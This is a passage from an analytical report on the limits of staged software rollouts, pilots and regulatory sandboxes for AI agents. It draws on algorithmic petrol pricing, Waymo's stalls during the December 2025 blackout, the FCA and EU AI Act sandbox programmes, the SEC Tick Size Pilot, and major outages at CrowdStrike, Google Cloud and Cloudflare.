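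In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. The size of the increase is less certain. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put it at almost 40% in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, while a webinar announcement from MSI (2024) gave 30%.

Here the direct effect itself depends on p. Suppose a software company tries its product at 1% of stations, chosen at random, and every market has two stations. An adopter's rival then has a 1% chance of having the software too. If margins rise by 38% when both stations have it and don't change otherwise, the average adopter's margin rises by about 0.4%, which would be hard to tell from noise. Random selection would hide the effect because it would rarely put two adopters in the same market, even though it normally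 makes a trial more reliable.

A trial would also have had to run for a long time, because margins began to rise only about a year after both rivals had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues think the algorithms needed that time to learn that undercutting doesn't pay. In markets where every station used the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. A company that put both stations in a town on the software and watched for six months would probably have reported no effect on margins.

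Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set prices, such as how quickly it reacted to a rival. Stations also chose whether to adopt, and those that did may have differed in other ways. To reduce that problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. They know of no direct evidence that any petrol company or software supplier broke competition law.

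### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind.

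In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area that day. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service less than an hour later. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

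The harm extended to people with no connection to Waymo. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later hearing by the county transport agency SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The account also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars.

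Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The cars shared a pool of human helpers, much as the purchasing agents share a price service. A trial of one car at a dark traffic light would have gone well, and even a small fleet in a small outage could not have exhausted the pool. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large the fleet could have grown before a blackout overwhelmed those workers.

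Some robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote workers who treat each car as a separate case may find that difficult.

This was a threshold failure, but not clearly a metastable one. Power was still out in parts of the city when Waymo withdrew its cars, so nobody knows whether the backlog would have outlasted the blackout.

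Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests for help, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. But ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. The cause may have been quite different this time, but measures aimed at dark traffic lights would do little for cars trapped in a crowd. This trigger came six months after the first.

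### Experiments that allow for spillovers

An operator can design a rollout to measure spillovers instead of assuming there are none. The simplest way is to give the new version to everyone in one closed region. Both petrol stations in a town would then have the software, so the higher margins could appear.

The region has to contain whatever the agents share. If all 500 purchasing agents in one city switch but keep using the national price service, p is only 0.05 for that service, and it recovers from an outage. The operator could instead give the city its own copy of the service, able to handle 50 requests a second against a normal load of 40. With all 500 agents on the new version, an outage would push the load to 160 and the copy would stay down. If an outage happened during the trial, this would reveal the problem without affecting the other 9,500 agents. But the trial would cover only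 one city, and agents or customers elsewhere may behave differently.

With many separate groups, the operator can vary p between them, for example by assigning ten towns to each of 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%. Comparing users of the old version across towns with different shares then measures the spillover. Comparing users of the new version shows whether its benefits or harms grow with adoption. Boehmer and colleagues describe this as the easiest case for estimating spillovers, provided they stay within each group. But the sample size is the number of towns, so a million users in 40 towns may still give an imprecise answer.

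Many systems can't be divided like that. Jones remarks that "most regulatory pilots are one village". This also describes the SEC's later Tick Size Pilot, whose groups of stocks all traded in the same market. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet are similarly hard to divide.

When there is only one group, an operator can run the new version for all users on randomly chosen days and the old version on the others. The difference in outcomes between the two sets of days directly estimates Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), including spillovers. This works well if effects appear and fade within hours, as changes in server load often do. It would fail for pricing software that takes a year to learn, and an agent's stored notes or a customer's lost trust can carry over from one day to the next. Each day on the new version also exposes every user, so the operator gives up the main protection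 of a staged rollout.

All of these designs still need a trigger to occur during the experiment. An operator can cause one deliberately, for example by cutting off the price service for a minute at a quiet time. In the wholesaler's case, this would give a warning even at a safe share. Recovery takes about 4 minutes with none of the new agents and 11.5 minutes with 5% of them. From those times, the operator can calculate that the load during the failure rose from 800 to 920. A straight line through these two points reaches 1,000, the load at which the system collapses, at p = 1/12.

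That calculation requires the operator to know which service will be overloaded, how its queue works and how load grows with p. Without that knowledge, a successful recovery is weak evidence. In the database test, for example, a difference of two percentage points in processing power separated recovery from collapse.

Testers can also create triggers in a simulation without hurting anyone. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before release, and flag any that punish a rival's price cut to keep prices high. Such a test would have to let the algorithms learn first, because an algorithm that needs a year of real competition to learn this strategy may look harmless on its first day.

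Injecting a trigger into a live system can cause the failure the test is meant to help prevent, which is one reason operators such as AWS look for these states in models first. The Twitter failure in the survey by Huang and colleagues began with a routine test of peak load on a busy day. The service was mature and had passed regular stress tests for years. The extra load made requests queue up, and the longer queue made the computers spend more time freeing memory, which slowed requests further. Engineers returned the load to its pre-test level, but the success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only when they restarted it.

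## Limited pilots and regulatory sandboxes

Most canary releases last hours or days, which is too short to catch slow failures, such as when customers gradually stop checking what an agent does. A pilot can run for months, and in a regulatory sandbox a regulator also approves the plan and follows the results.

### How a pilot limits the damage

Suppose a bank has built an agent that pays household bills. The bank invites 5,000 customers, explains what the agent may do and gets their consent. The agent can spend up to £300 a month for each customer, and only with companies that customer has paid before. Staff review unusual payments, and the bank refunds mistakes. A named manager sees the complaints and refunds every week and can stop the pilot. After six months, the bank uses criteria it wrote down at the start to decide whether to expand the pilot, change the agent or withdraw it. If the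 bank withdraws the agent, it has to make sure that customers who cancelled their direct debits don't miss their next payment.

These limits cap the customers' direct losses at £1.5 million a month (5,000 × £300), but not the harm to anyone else. A small group of agents can still overload a shared service, as the purchasing agents with unlucky retry settings did at an exposure share of 10%.

To run its pilot in a regulatory sandbox, the bank has to apply for a place, and the regulator can end the test. In return, the bank gets advice on how the rules apply to its agent and sometimes a temporary exemption from one of them.

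Regulators also use "sandbox" for a service that gives firms data and computing power for simulated experiments away from customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers both kinds of sandbox.

### The FCA's two programmes

The FCA built its Supercharged Sandbox with the chipmaker Nvidia for firms with early-stage ideas. The FCA lists 23 firms in the first cohort, ranging from start-ups to Virgin Money. They used the sandbox's computing power, data and AI tools to develop products for consumers, compliance departments and wholesale markets, and presented these products in January 2026.

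AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, a firm needs a working prototype that it plans to deploy within months. It must have identified the risks and done some testing, and it must be able to show how it would measure those risks in live use. The FCA also expects it to hold any licence the activity requires.

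Participation has three phases. The firm first agrees the main risks and safeguards with the FCA and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. They then examine whether the firm's tests, controls and monitoring address those risks. Once that is done, the firm runs the system with customers, measures it against the agreed risks, and assesses the findings with the FCA.

The terms set no standard cap on customers or spending, because the safeguards depend on the product. Live testing lasts about six months per cohort. The FCA can suspend a firm at any time, and a firm that materially changes its use of AI has to discuss the change with the FCA. This requirement is sensible because evidence about one version of an agent may not apply to the next.

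The FCA calls AI Live Testing exploratory and excludes auditing and technical certification from it, so a bank can't cite its participation as proof that its agent is safe.

The first cohort joined in October 2025 and included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. FCA (2026) names eight firms in the second: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows and UBS. Their projects include helping with investments, explaining credit scores, checking identities, detecting money laundering, and making *agentic payments*, in which an agent pays on someone's behalf. Testing began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA had planned to publish its evaluation in late 2026, but the updated page for *FS25/5* (2025) now gives the first quarter of 2027. Until then, nobody outside the programme can tell how often live testing caught problems that earlier tests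 had missed.

On 19 October, the FCA released *AI in financial services* (2026), the good-practice report it had promised for this year. It gives examples of good and poor practice from both programmes and from the FCA's ordinary supervision. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the report focuses on how firms treat customers, governance and accountability, and whether services can withstand disruption. It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). The examples help firms design pilots, but they don't measure whether pilots work.

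Agents that move money also raise legal questions that a simulation can't settle. The FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. Albu explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments at all. The regulated firm remains responsible even if another company built the agent. In a pilot, disputes about consent and liability come up while the sums are still small.

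### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which firms can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions. The firm and the authority agree on a plan with safeguards. Under the amended *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, that plan must also include any plan for real-world testing, so the firm doesn't need separate documents.

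*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several EU deadlines in July 2026. Each member state must now have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. According to the law firm Cooley, the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, on 2 August 2028. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a firm that immediately begins a six-month test of a hiring system there will still be testing when the duties for such systems take effect.

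The amendments also allow the European Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox. It would cover, among others, systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. Many agents sold by the large AI developers would probably qualify. Start-ups and smaller companies get priority.

Firms can also test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. This option used to cover only stand-alone uses such as hiring. The 2026 amendments extend it to regulated products, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* dates the extension to 2 August 2026. For some products governed mostly by their own safety laws, including machinery, a member state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission.

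The Act's original 2024 text set the main conditions for these tests. An authority has to approve the plan, and participants normally have to give informed consent. The firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is easy for a hiring recommendation but harder for a payment an agent has already made. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

The 2024 text of the Act provides for a sandbox exit report, which authorities should view favourably when they later check whether a product complies. Firms that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to others. An exit report therefore has more legal weight than completing AI Live Testing, but it is evidence about only one system under one plan.

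| Programme | Real customers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | No | First cohort has finished |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Yes | Second cohort tests until the end of 2026; evaluation in early 2027 |
| EU national sandboxes | Sometimes | At least one per country by 2 August 2027 |
| EU real-world testing outside sandboxes | Yes | Open to more products since 2 August 2026 |

### One firm at a time

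A supervised pilot is a good way to find problems inside one firm. Customers complain, and staff can ask them what they expected the agent to do. Lawyers find out which rules are unclear. The regulator can check whether the manager responsible for stopping the agent gets the information in time to act.

Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA examines AI "at the level of the deploying enterprise" because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The discovery phase also covers effects on the wider market where relevant, but through discussion rather than observation.

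The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers comments from 67 organisations. Many welcomed the chance to see how AI handles real data and real users. A small number pointed out that firms increasingly chain AI systems together, so testers need to check the interactions too. A few said that rare events with severe effects are hard to test for.

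The bank's pilot shows how little evidence about interactions one firm can collect. Suppose its 5,000 customers make 20 payments each a month, or 600,000 over six months, and one payment in a thousand goes to a business whose own agent handles it. Then only 600 payments have an agent on both sides. If nothing goes wrong, the 3/n rule gives two very different bounds:

- for all payments, 3/600,000, or a failure rate of at most 1 in 200,000;
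- for payments between two agents, 3/600, or at most 1 in 200.

If half of all businesses later adopt agents, the same customers will make 300,000 agent-to-agent payments in six months. A failure rate of 1 in 200, which the clean pilot could not have ruled out, would then cause 1,500 failures. Even these bounds assume that failures are independent.

The bank could get much better evidence by recruiting the businesses that its customers pay, so that most payments in the pilot have an agent on both sides. A regulator is well placed to arrange this because it already has several firms in each cohort. But AI Live Testing ties each firm's participation to its own use of AI, and the terms don't provide for participants' agents to deal with one another. Rivals that tested pricing agents together would also have to be careful about competition law, which the FCA reminds applicants to obey. And the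 interacting firms would still form only one market, so a pilot with no failures would count as one observation.

A regulator can spot one shared weakness even if the participants never interact. If six of eight participants rent the same model, a fault in that model could hit all six at once. No participant can see this shared dependence from its own records, but the FCA can ask each of them who supplies its model. The FCA would then know about the dependence, but not what would happen if the supplier failed.

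Extra supervision can also hide failures between agents. Reid and colleagues note that people often work more closely with agents in a pilot than they will after full release, and may resolve coordination problems before they surface. For example, a couple's two agents might both try to pay the same electricity bill. If reviewers in the pilot stop 19 of 20 duplicate payments, the bank gets one complaint. After full release, with too few reviewers to check most payments, the same agents would cause up to 20 times as many complaints.

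The bank can correct for this by recording a failure each time a reviewer stops a payment. It can also reduce the reviewing in steps while the group is still small, to see how the agents behave with the level of supervision they will have later. Reid and colleagues recommend investigating any disagreement between stages of testing before moving to the next one. This applies even when a pilot has far fewer failures than the simulation forecast, since the simulation may have been too pessimistic, or the reviewers may have been fixing problems without recording them.

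Supervision that works in a pilot can itself fail at scale, as Waymo's remote confirmation checks did in the San Francisco power cut.

### The Tick Size Pilot

Regulators have also run pilots on whole markets, where participants react to one another. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019), by senior academics, uses the SEC's Tick Size Pilot as its main example. For two years, the pilot raised the *tick*, the smallest step between quoted share prices, from one cent to five for a chosen set of stocks, while comparable stocks stayed at one cent.

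Supporters hoped a larger tick would encourage analysts to cover more of these stocks. Coverage didn't increase, but investors' trading costs rose substantially. The Roundtable gives three reasons why even a well-designed market pilot is less reliable than a good medical trial.

Market pilots can't be *blind*, because traders always know which rule applies to a stock. Those with an interest in the final decision can change their behaviour to influence it. In a blind drug trial, patients don't know whether they have received the drug, so their expectations can't affect the comparison. A canary is closer to a blind trial, since users often don't know which version they have. A firm in a sandbox knows its regulator is watching and may assign its best staff to the test.

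Market pilots also have spillovers. The five-cent tick made it more expensive to trade on price gaps between the affected stocks and all others. This trading, called *arbitrage*, helps keep prices accurate, so the pilot probably affected price accuracy in the comparison group too. The difference between the groups is then an inaccurate estimate of the effect of a market-wide change, as it was in the SEC's earlier short-sale pilot.

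Market pilots are often too short. An investment firm may need more than two years to notice a new incentive and hire analysts, and it has little reason to hire them if the rule may soon end. So the lack of extra coverage could mean that the larger tick didn't work or that the pilot ended too early. The Roundtable thinks the idea was weak from the start, because a dealer who pays for research can't stop rival dealers from benefiting.

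Pilots of agents can also be too short or too small to show how other people will respond to them. A shop won't redesign its website for a payment agent that may be gone in six months. Fraudsters have little to gain from learning to deceive an agent with 5,000 users, but far more if it has five million. The pricing software at German petrol stations took about a year to raise margins, so a shorter pilot could have missed the increase.

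The Roundtable also argues that the SEC could have learned most of this more cheaply. A five-cent tick on a $50 stock is 0.1% of the price, the same as a one-cent tick on a $10 stock, so existing data on $10 stocks showed roughly what would happen. The SEC also had data from the tick reductions of 1997 and 2001. In 1994 the economist Larry Harris used such comparisons to forecast the effects of a smaller tick, and according to the Roundtable the actual effects were close to his forecasts. Harris was the Roundtable's executive director, so this is not an independent assessment. Still, he forecast the effect of a market-wide change without a pilot and could later check the result.

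### When a pilot is worth running

The Roundtable supports pilots under four conditions. The effects must be genuinely uncertain. The pilot must be able to reduce that uncertainty without much distortion from spillovers or strategic behaviour. It must not cost too much compared with other ways of gathering evidence. Finally, enough people must be willing to accept the outcome.

The Tick Size Pilot did badly on the first condition because so much data already existed. A pilot of payment agents would do much better, since nobody has decades of records on agents that pay other agents. Existing data on human payments would help a bank predict payment volume, but not what happens when a customer's agent and a shop's agent disagree about a refund.

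The second condition depends on the question being asked. Spillovers probably matter little when a bank wants to know whether its agent pays the right bills, but they matter a great deal when a regulator wants to know whether pricing agents will keep prices high.

Even the Tick Size Pilot produced one useful surprise, which was unrelated to analyst coverage. The Roundtable says the pilot's main new finding was that high-speed traders exploited the wider gap between buying and selling prices by getting ahead of other traders, at significant cost to public investors. They did this on "inverted" exchanges, which pay those who accept an offer and charge those who post one, the reverse of the usual fees. A simulation would have shown this only if the modeller had included those exchanges and traders able to exploit them. In the live market, the traders found the opportunity themselves.

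*The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* (Harris, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) returns to the subject using several SEC pilots, and lists selection bias, spillovers and the lack of blinding among the dangers. It develops the Roundtable's argument but doesn't independently confirm it, because all four authors were contacts for the 2019 statement.

Selection bias is a serious concern for sandboxes. Firms volunteer for AI Live Testing, and the FCA picks those with mature products and evidence of good governance. Firms that never applied may have many failures even if the selected firms have few. The Roundtable also advises regulators to publish their plans for analysing a pilot in advance and to share the data with outside researchers. AI Live Testing agrees its measures with each firm before the live phase, but much of what firms tell the FCA is confidential.

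There is little evidence on whether sandboxes prevent failures. The FCA reports that applications to its older Regulatory Sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49% in a year, which shows only that firms want to take part. In a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering that sandbox than comparable firms outside it. This suggests that investors value the regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that the firms' products were safe.

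A better test would compare failures after full release between firms that took part and similar firms that didn't. The FCA can't promise every eligible applicant a place, so it could choose among them by lottery, which would remove most of the selection bias. But with about fifteen places over two cohorts, the comparison could detect only very large differences.

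## How software operators combine models, load tests and staged release

A pilot that runs for months can still end before the first serious outage or surge. Companies that run large online services have this problem with every release, so they use models that need little computing power to find the conditions in which a service might collapse, then reproduce those conditions on real machines. They also cause faults on purpose, and they still release the new version in steps.

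### One queue, tested in several ways

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built to find metastable failures before they happen in services that queue incoming requests. An engineer first writes a short Python description of the service, stating how fast requests arrive, how long each one takes, how many the server handles at once, how long the queue can get, and when clients give up and retry. The same description then feeds a series of tools, each slower and more realistic than the one before.

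| Tool | Input | Output | Running time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing model, drawn as a map | The description | The direction in which the queue and the retries will probably move from any starting point | Milliseconds | As in the next row |
| Queueing model, solved | The description | Average queue length; expected time to recover from a full queue | Seconds to minutes | Individual timers and retry counts, which it replaces with averages |
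| Event-by-event simulator | The description and a schedule of loads | The history of every request | Minutes | Networks, processors and other real equipment |
| Emulator | The same, with invented or measured service times | Response times on AWS's own infrastructure | Hours | The service's actual work: the server only waits for a realistic time |
| Stress test | One setting that the other tools predict will fail | The behaviour of the actual service | Hours or more | Real customers, since a program generates the requests |

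The queueing model tracks only the length of the queue and the number of failed requests waiting to be retried. An arriving request adds one to the queue, and a finished request removes one. The model, a continuous-time Markov chain, gives the probability of each change given the current values of both numbers.

In the paper's example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. The queue holds at most 150 requests. On the map, a short queue tends to empty, but once about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to retry, both numbers tend to grow.

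The simulator then runs a surge in which the load stays at 5 requests a second for five minutes, rises to 15 for ten minutes, and returns to 5 for half an hour. The service recovers with a queue limit of 35, but is still stuck at the end with a limit of 150.

The difference comes from how long requests wait. If the server handles 10 requests a second, a request that joins a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, but its client gives up after five. The server therefore spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. Each request can lead to six attempts, so the load can climb towards 30 a second even after the surge ends. With a queue of 35, the wait is about 3.5 seconds. The server turns away the excess but answers the requests it accepts before their clients give up, so it catches up once the surge ends.

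The server can answer only 50 requests in five seconds, so a place in the queue beyond about the fiftieth is useless to these clients. Shortening the queue therefore does little harm. The server starts turning requests away after about seven seconds of the surge instead of 30, but most of the extra requests it rejects would have timed out anyway.

The model can also save money on server capacity. Under the general safety rule from the survey of metastable failures, a service whose load can grow sixfold should run at no more than a sixth of its capacity, so this server would need three times its present capacity. The simulation suggests that a shorter queue would be enough, at least for a surge of this size.

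*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of queueing model. In one of its examples, the queue's direction of drift changes at about 65 requests. The expected recovery time rises sharply as the queue grows towards such a tipping point, so a small error in the estimated queue length can lead to a large error in the forecast.

### How cheap and costly tests correct each other

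Testing a real service at every combination of load, queue limit and retry policy would cost far too much. Engineers at AWS can instead run thousands of combinations through the queueing model, then check the interesting ones in a few dozen simulations. They run even fewer in the emulator and only one in the stress test.

The slower tools also reveal mistakes in the faster ones. If the emulator and the simulator give different results, the simulator lacks something that matters, and engineers have to add it. In the example, the service got stuck in both, but after the surge the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the emulator. Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the cause when they published. The simulator correctly predicted that the service would not recover, but it would be less reliable for deciding how much traffic to block during a real collapse, because that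 depends on the number of retries.

The queueing model is the hardest tool to correct because its averages become less accurate as retries multiply, which is when a metastable failure is developing. Isaacs and colleagues hoped to estimate the model's probabilities from many short simulator runs, but that work was unfinished.

They also report that service operators find the stress test by far the most credible step. Operators see little practical value in results from the models, simulator or emulator until a test of the real service confirms the prediction. Triggering even one metastable failure on demand is useful because it gives engineers a specific problem to fix.

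This makes the tools better at proving that a service is vulnerable than at proving that it is safe. A stress test that breaks the service proves the vulnerability, but if the service survives, it may be sound or the models may have selected the wrong setting to test. AWS wants to rule out metastable failures in all its services, but Isaacs and colleagues describe their work as first steps. They had simulated at most three interdependent services, and they don't say how many vulnerabilities they had found in real ones.

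Operators of AI agents could use the same approach for a shared service, such as the wholesaler's price service in the earlier example. The model would be weakest in its description of the clients, because ordinary software retries according to a written rule, whereas an agent that gets no reply may rephrase its query, try another supplier or start a second agent to help. An operator would have to measure this behavior in live use before modeling it.

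Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, which predates today's agents, also warns that load can grow without new users when software sends requests on its own. When every request follows a click, doubling the load takes twice as many users. But an app that checks for updates every 60 seconds instead of every 600 produces ten times the load with the same number of users.

Google's engineers also found it very hard to predict from theory how a service will react to overload. One of their services recorded debugging information after every error, which took more computing power than handling a normal request. As errors increased, the service spent more of its time recording them, until it stopped completely. A queueing model would have shown this only if somebody had thought to measure the computing power each error used, so Google requires load tests for most launches.

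Load tests also miss some problems. Google notes that people may use a new product differently in its first days than later, and that some launches drew up to 15 times the expected traffic. The company therefore also releases features gradually, often shipping them switched off and then using a setting called a *feature flag* to turn them on for a growing share of users. If a feature adds load to Google's servers, engineers can watch the load rise with each step.

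### Causing faults on purpose

A gradual release exposes a fault only if something happens to trigger it, so some operators deliberately cause faults in a live system to find out whether it keeps working. This practice is called *chaos engineering*. Netflix made it popular from about 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Netflix later built a system that causes a fault for a small group of users, compares them with a control group, and stops if too many people can't play videos.

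Such an experiment could have exposed the retry problem in the wholesaler's example, which an ordinary 1% canary did not reveal. The operator could delay the service's replies to the new agents in that canary, and to an equal number of old agents, so that their requests time out. The old agents would make one attempt per request, while the new ones would make four. Total load would rise only from 800 requests a second to 824, well within the service's capacity of 1,000, so other users would not notice.

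The experiment is too small to bring the service down, but it measures how many attempts the new agents make per request. The operator can use that number to forecast the load during an outage at full deployment, then check the forecast first in a simulator and then on a separate copy of the service. This works only if someone chooses the right fault and counts attempts as well as failures.

A small experiment can't show whether the rest of a system can take over when a large part of it fails. To test that, an operator has to shut that part down, or at least move its traffic elsewhere. Netflix has practised this with whole geographical regions.

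A power failure in Google's London region shows why such exercises also need to cover unusual states. According to Google Cloud (2026), a data centre there had two main power lines and backup generators. A routine generator test on 14 October 2026 revealed problems, and staff disconnected one line for repairs. Six days later, a cable fault cut the other. The generators didn't start because the controller's sensors were on the supply side of the open switch and still detected power on the disconnected line. Batteries kept the site running for a few minutes.

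Customers' work then moved automatically to the region's two neighbouring zones, which ran short of capacity. The disruption lasted just over six hours. Google had designed its regional services to survive the loss of one zone. It had also tested the generators less than a week earlier, but with both lines connected, so the test could not have revealed the fault. Google has since repeated the generator test under full load and is expanding its tests of sudden power loss.

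Exercises can also cause outages, as a load test did at Twitter. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists a more recent case at Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software. On 13 November 2026, services at its backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left them with inconsistent data. The trade site UC Today attributed the outage to a test of the backup.

### Changes that skipped the stages

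In four large outages in 2024 and 2025, the operator had a working staged-release system but did not use it for part of the change. One outage was at CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on other companies' computers, one was at Google Cloud, and two were at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites.

| Outage | Released in stages | Sent everywhere at once | A cheap test that would probably have caught it |
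|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | The security software | New detection rules | Loading the rules on one computer |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | New code for checking usage limits | The first policy that made the code run | Running the code on a policy with blank fields |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A data file that the database produced | Loading the file on one server |
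| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A larger memory buffer | A setting that turned off an internal tool | Applying the setting to a few servers |

CrowdStrike released new versions of its software first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that its detection rules skipped these stages and went straight to customers' computers. The company had released rules this way several times that spring without trouble. On 19 July, a new set of rules crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but this didn't restart the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% were back online.

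CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the five-month-old defect to a rule template with 21 fields, for which the software supplied only 20 values. The template passed its automated tests and a stress test, and the first four sets of rules based on it worked in live use. In all of these tests and releases, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July rules were the first to require it, so the earlier successes gave no evidence about whether the last field worked.

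CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules in the component that will read it, and tests each field with a non-wildcard value. It also releases rules in stages, starting with a canary deployment, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

Google's outage began with code that had passed through every stage of release without running. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprints Google's report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing new code, region by region, in a service that checks each request against the customer's permissions and limits. The code would run only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did until 12 June, when someone added one with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the service crashed in every region.

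Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched the code off everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered quickly. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of the service restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

The crash and the database overload were different failures, and the same test would not have caught both. According to Google, a feature flag would have exposed the crash in staging, which is plausible because one bad policy was enough to cause it. But a few restarts in a canary would not have overloaded the database. Finding that problem required a model or a load test in which the whole region restarted at once. Google has promised to spread such data gradually and to put flags on changes to critical programs. It also plans to make restarting programs wait for random, lengthening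 intervals so that they don't all reach the database together.

Cloudflare's November 2025 outage shows that releasing one component in stages doesn't always limit how many people a failure affects. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file that helps Cloudflare's servers recognise bots. Cloudflare was gradually changing permissions on that database, and the query returned duplicate entries on the machines it had already updated. The duplicates increased the file from about 60 traits of web traffic to more than the servers' limit of 200, which caused the software that handles traffic to fail (Cloudflare, 2025).

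The query could run on any database machine, and its result went to the entire network. If a tenth of the machines had the new permissions, about a tenth of the files would be bad, but each bad file would reach every server and expose all customers. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

The US Federal Aviation Administration may have had an even more extreme case on 13 November 2026, when a saturated network led it to stop departures nationwide. Hochstein reports a working hypothesis that the trigger was one new router at a site in Arkansas.

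Less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare had another. According to Cloudflare (2025), it was enlarging a memory buffer in stages to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. During the first stages, it found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so engineers turned it off through a system that changes settings worldwide within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. The staged release had caught the problem with the tool as intended, but the quick fix that caused the outage wasn't released in stages.

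Both Cloudflare changes and the CrowdStrike rules helped defend against attackers, so their operators had good reason to release them quickly. But in each case the software failed as soon as it processed the bad input, so releasing to a few machines for a few minutes would have been enough to reveal the failure. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

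By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases settings and data files in stages and automatically rolls them back if something goes wrong. Its servers also keep the last working file when they can't read a new one. The company expects that the same faulty file would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic. That seems likely, but it is Cloudflare's own assessment, and the system's first large unplanned test may involve a quite different fault.

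Agents depend heavily on settings and data that change between releases. Suppose the online shop from the canary example has spent a month moving its refund agent from 1% to 100% of customers. An employee then edits the refund policy that the agent looks up before each decision and accidentally deletes the maximum refund. Every conversation uses the new text within seconds, although the agent's version number hasn't changed. To prevent this, the shop would have to try the edited policy in a few conversations first and compare them with a control, as it did with the agent.

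### Microsoft's outage after three quiet months

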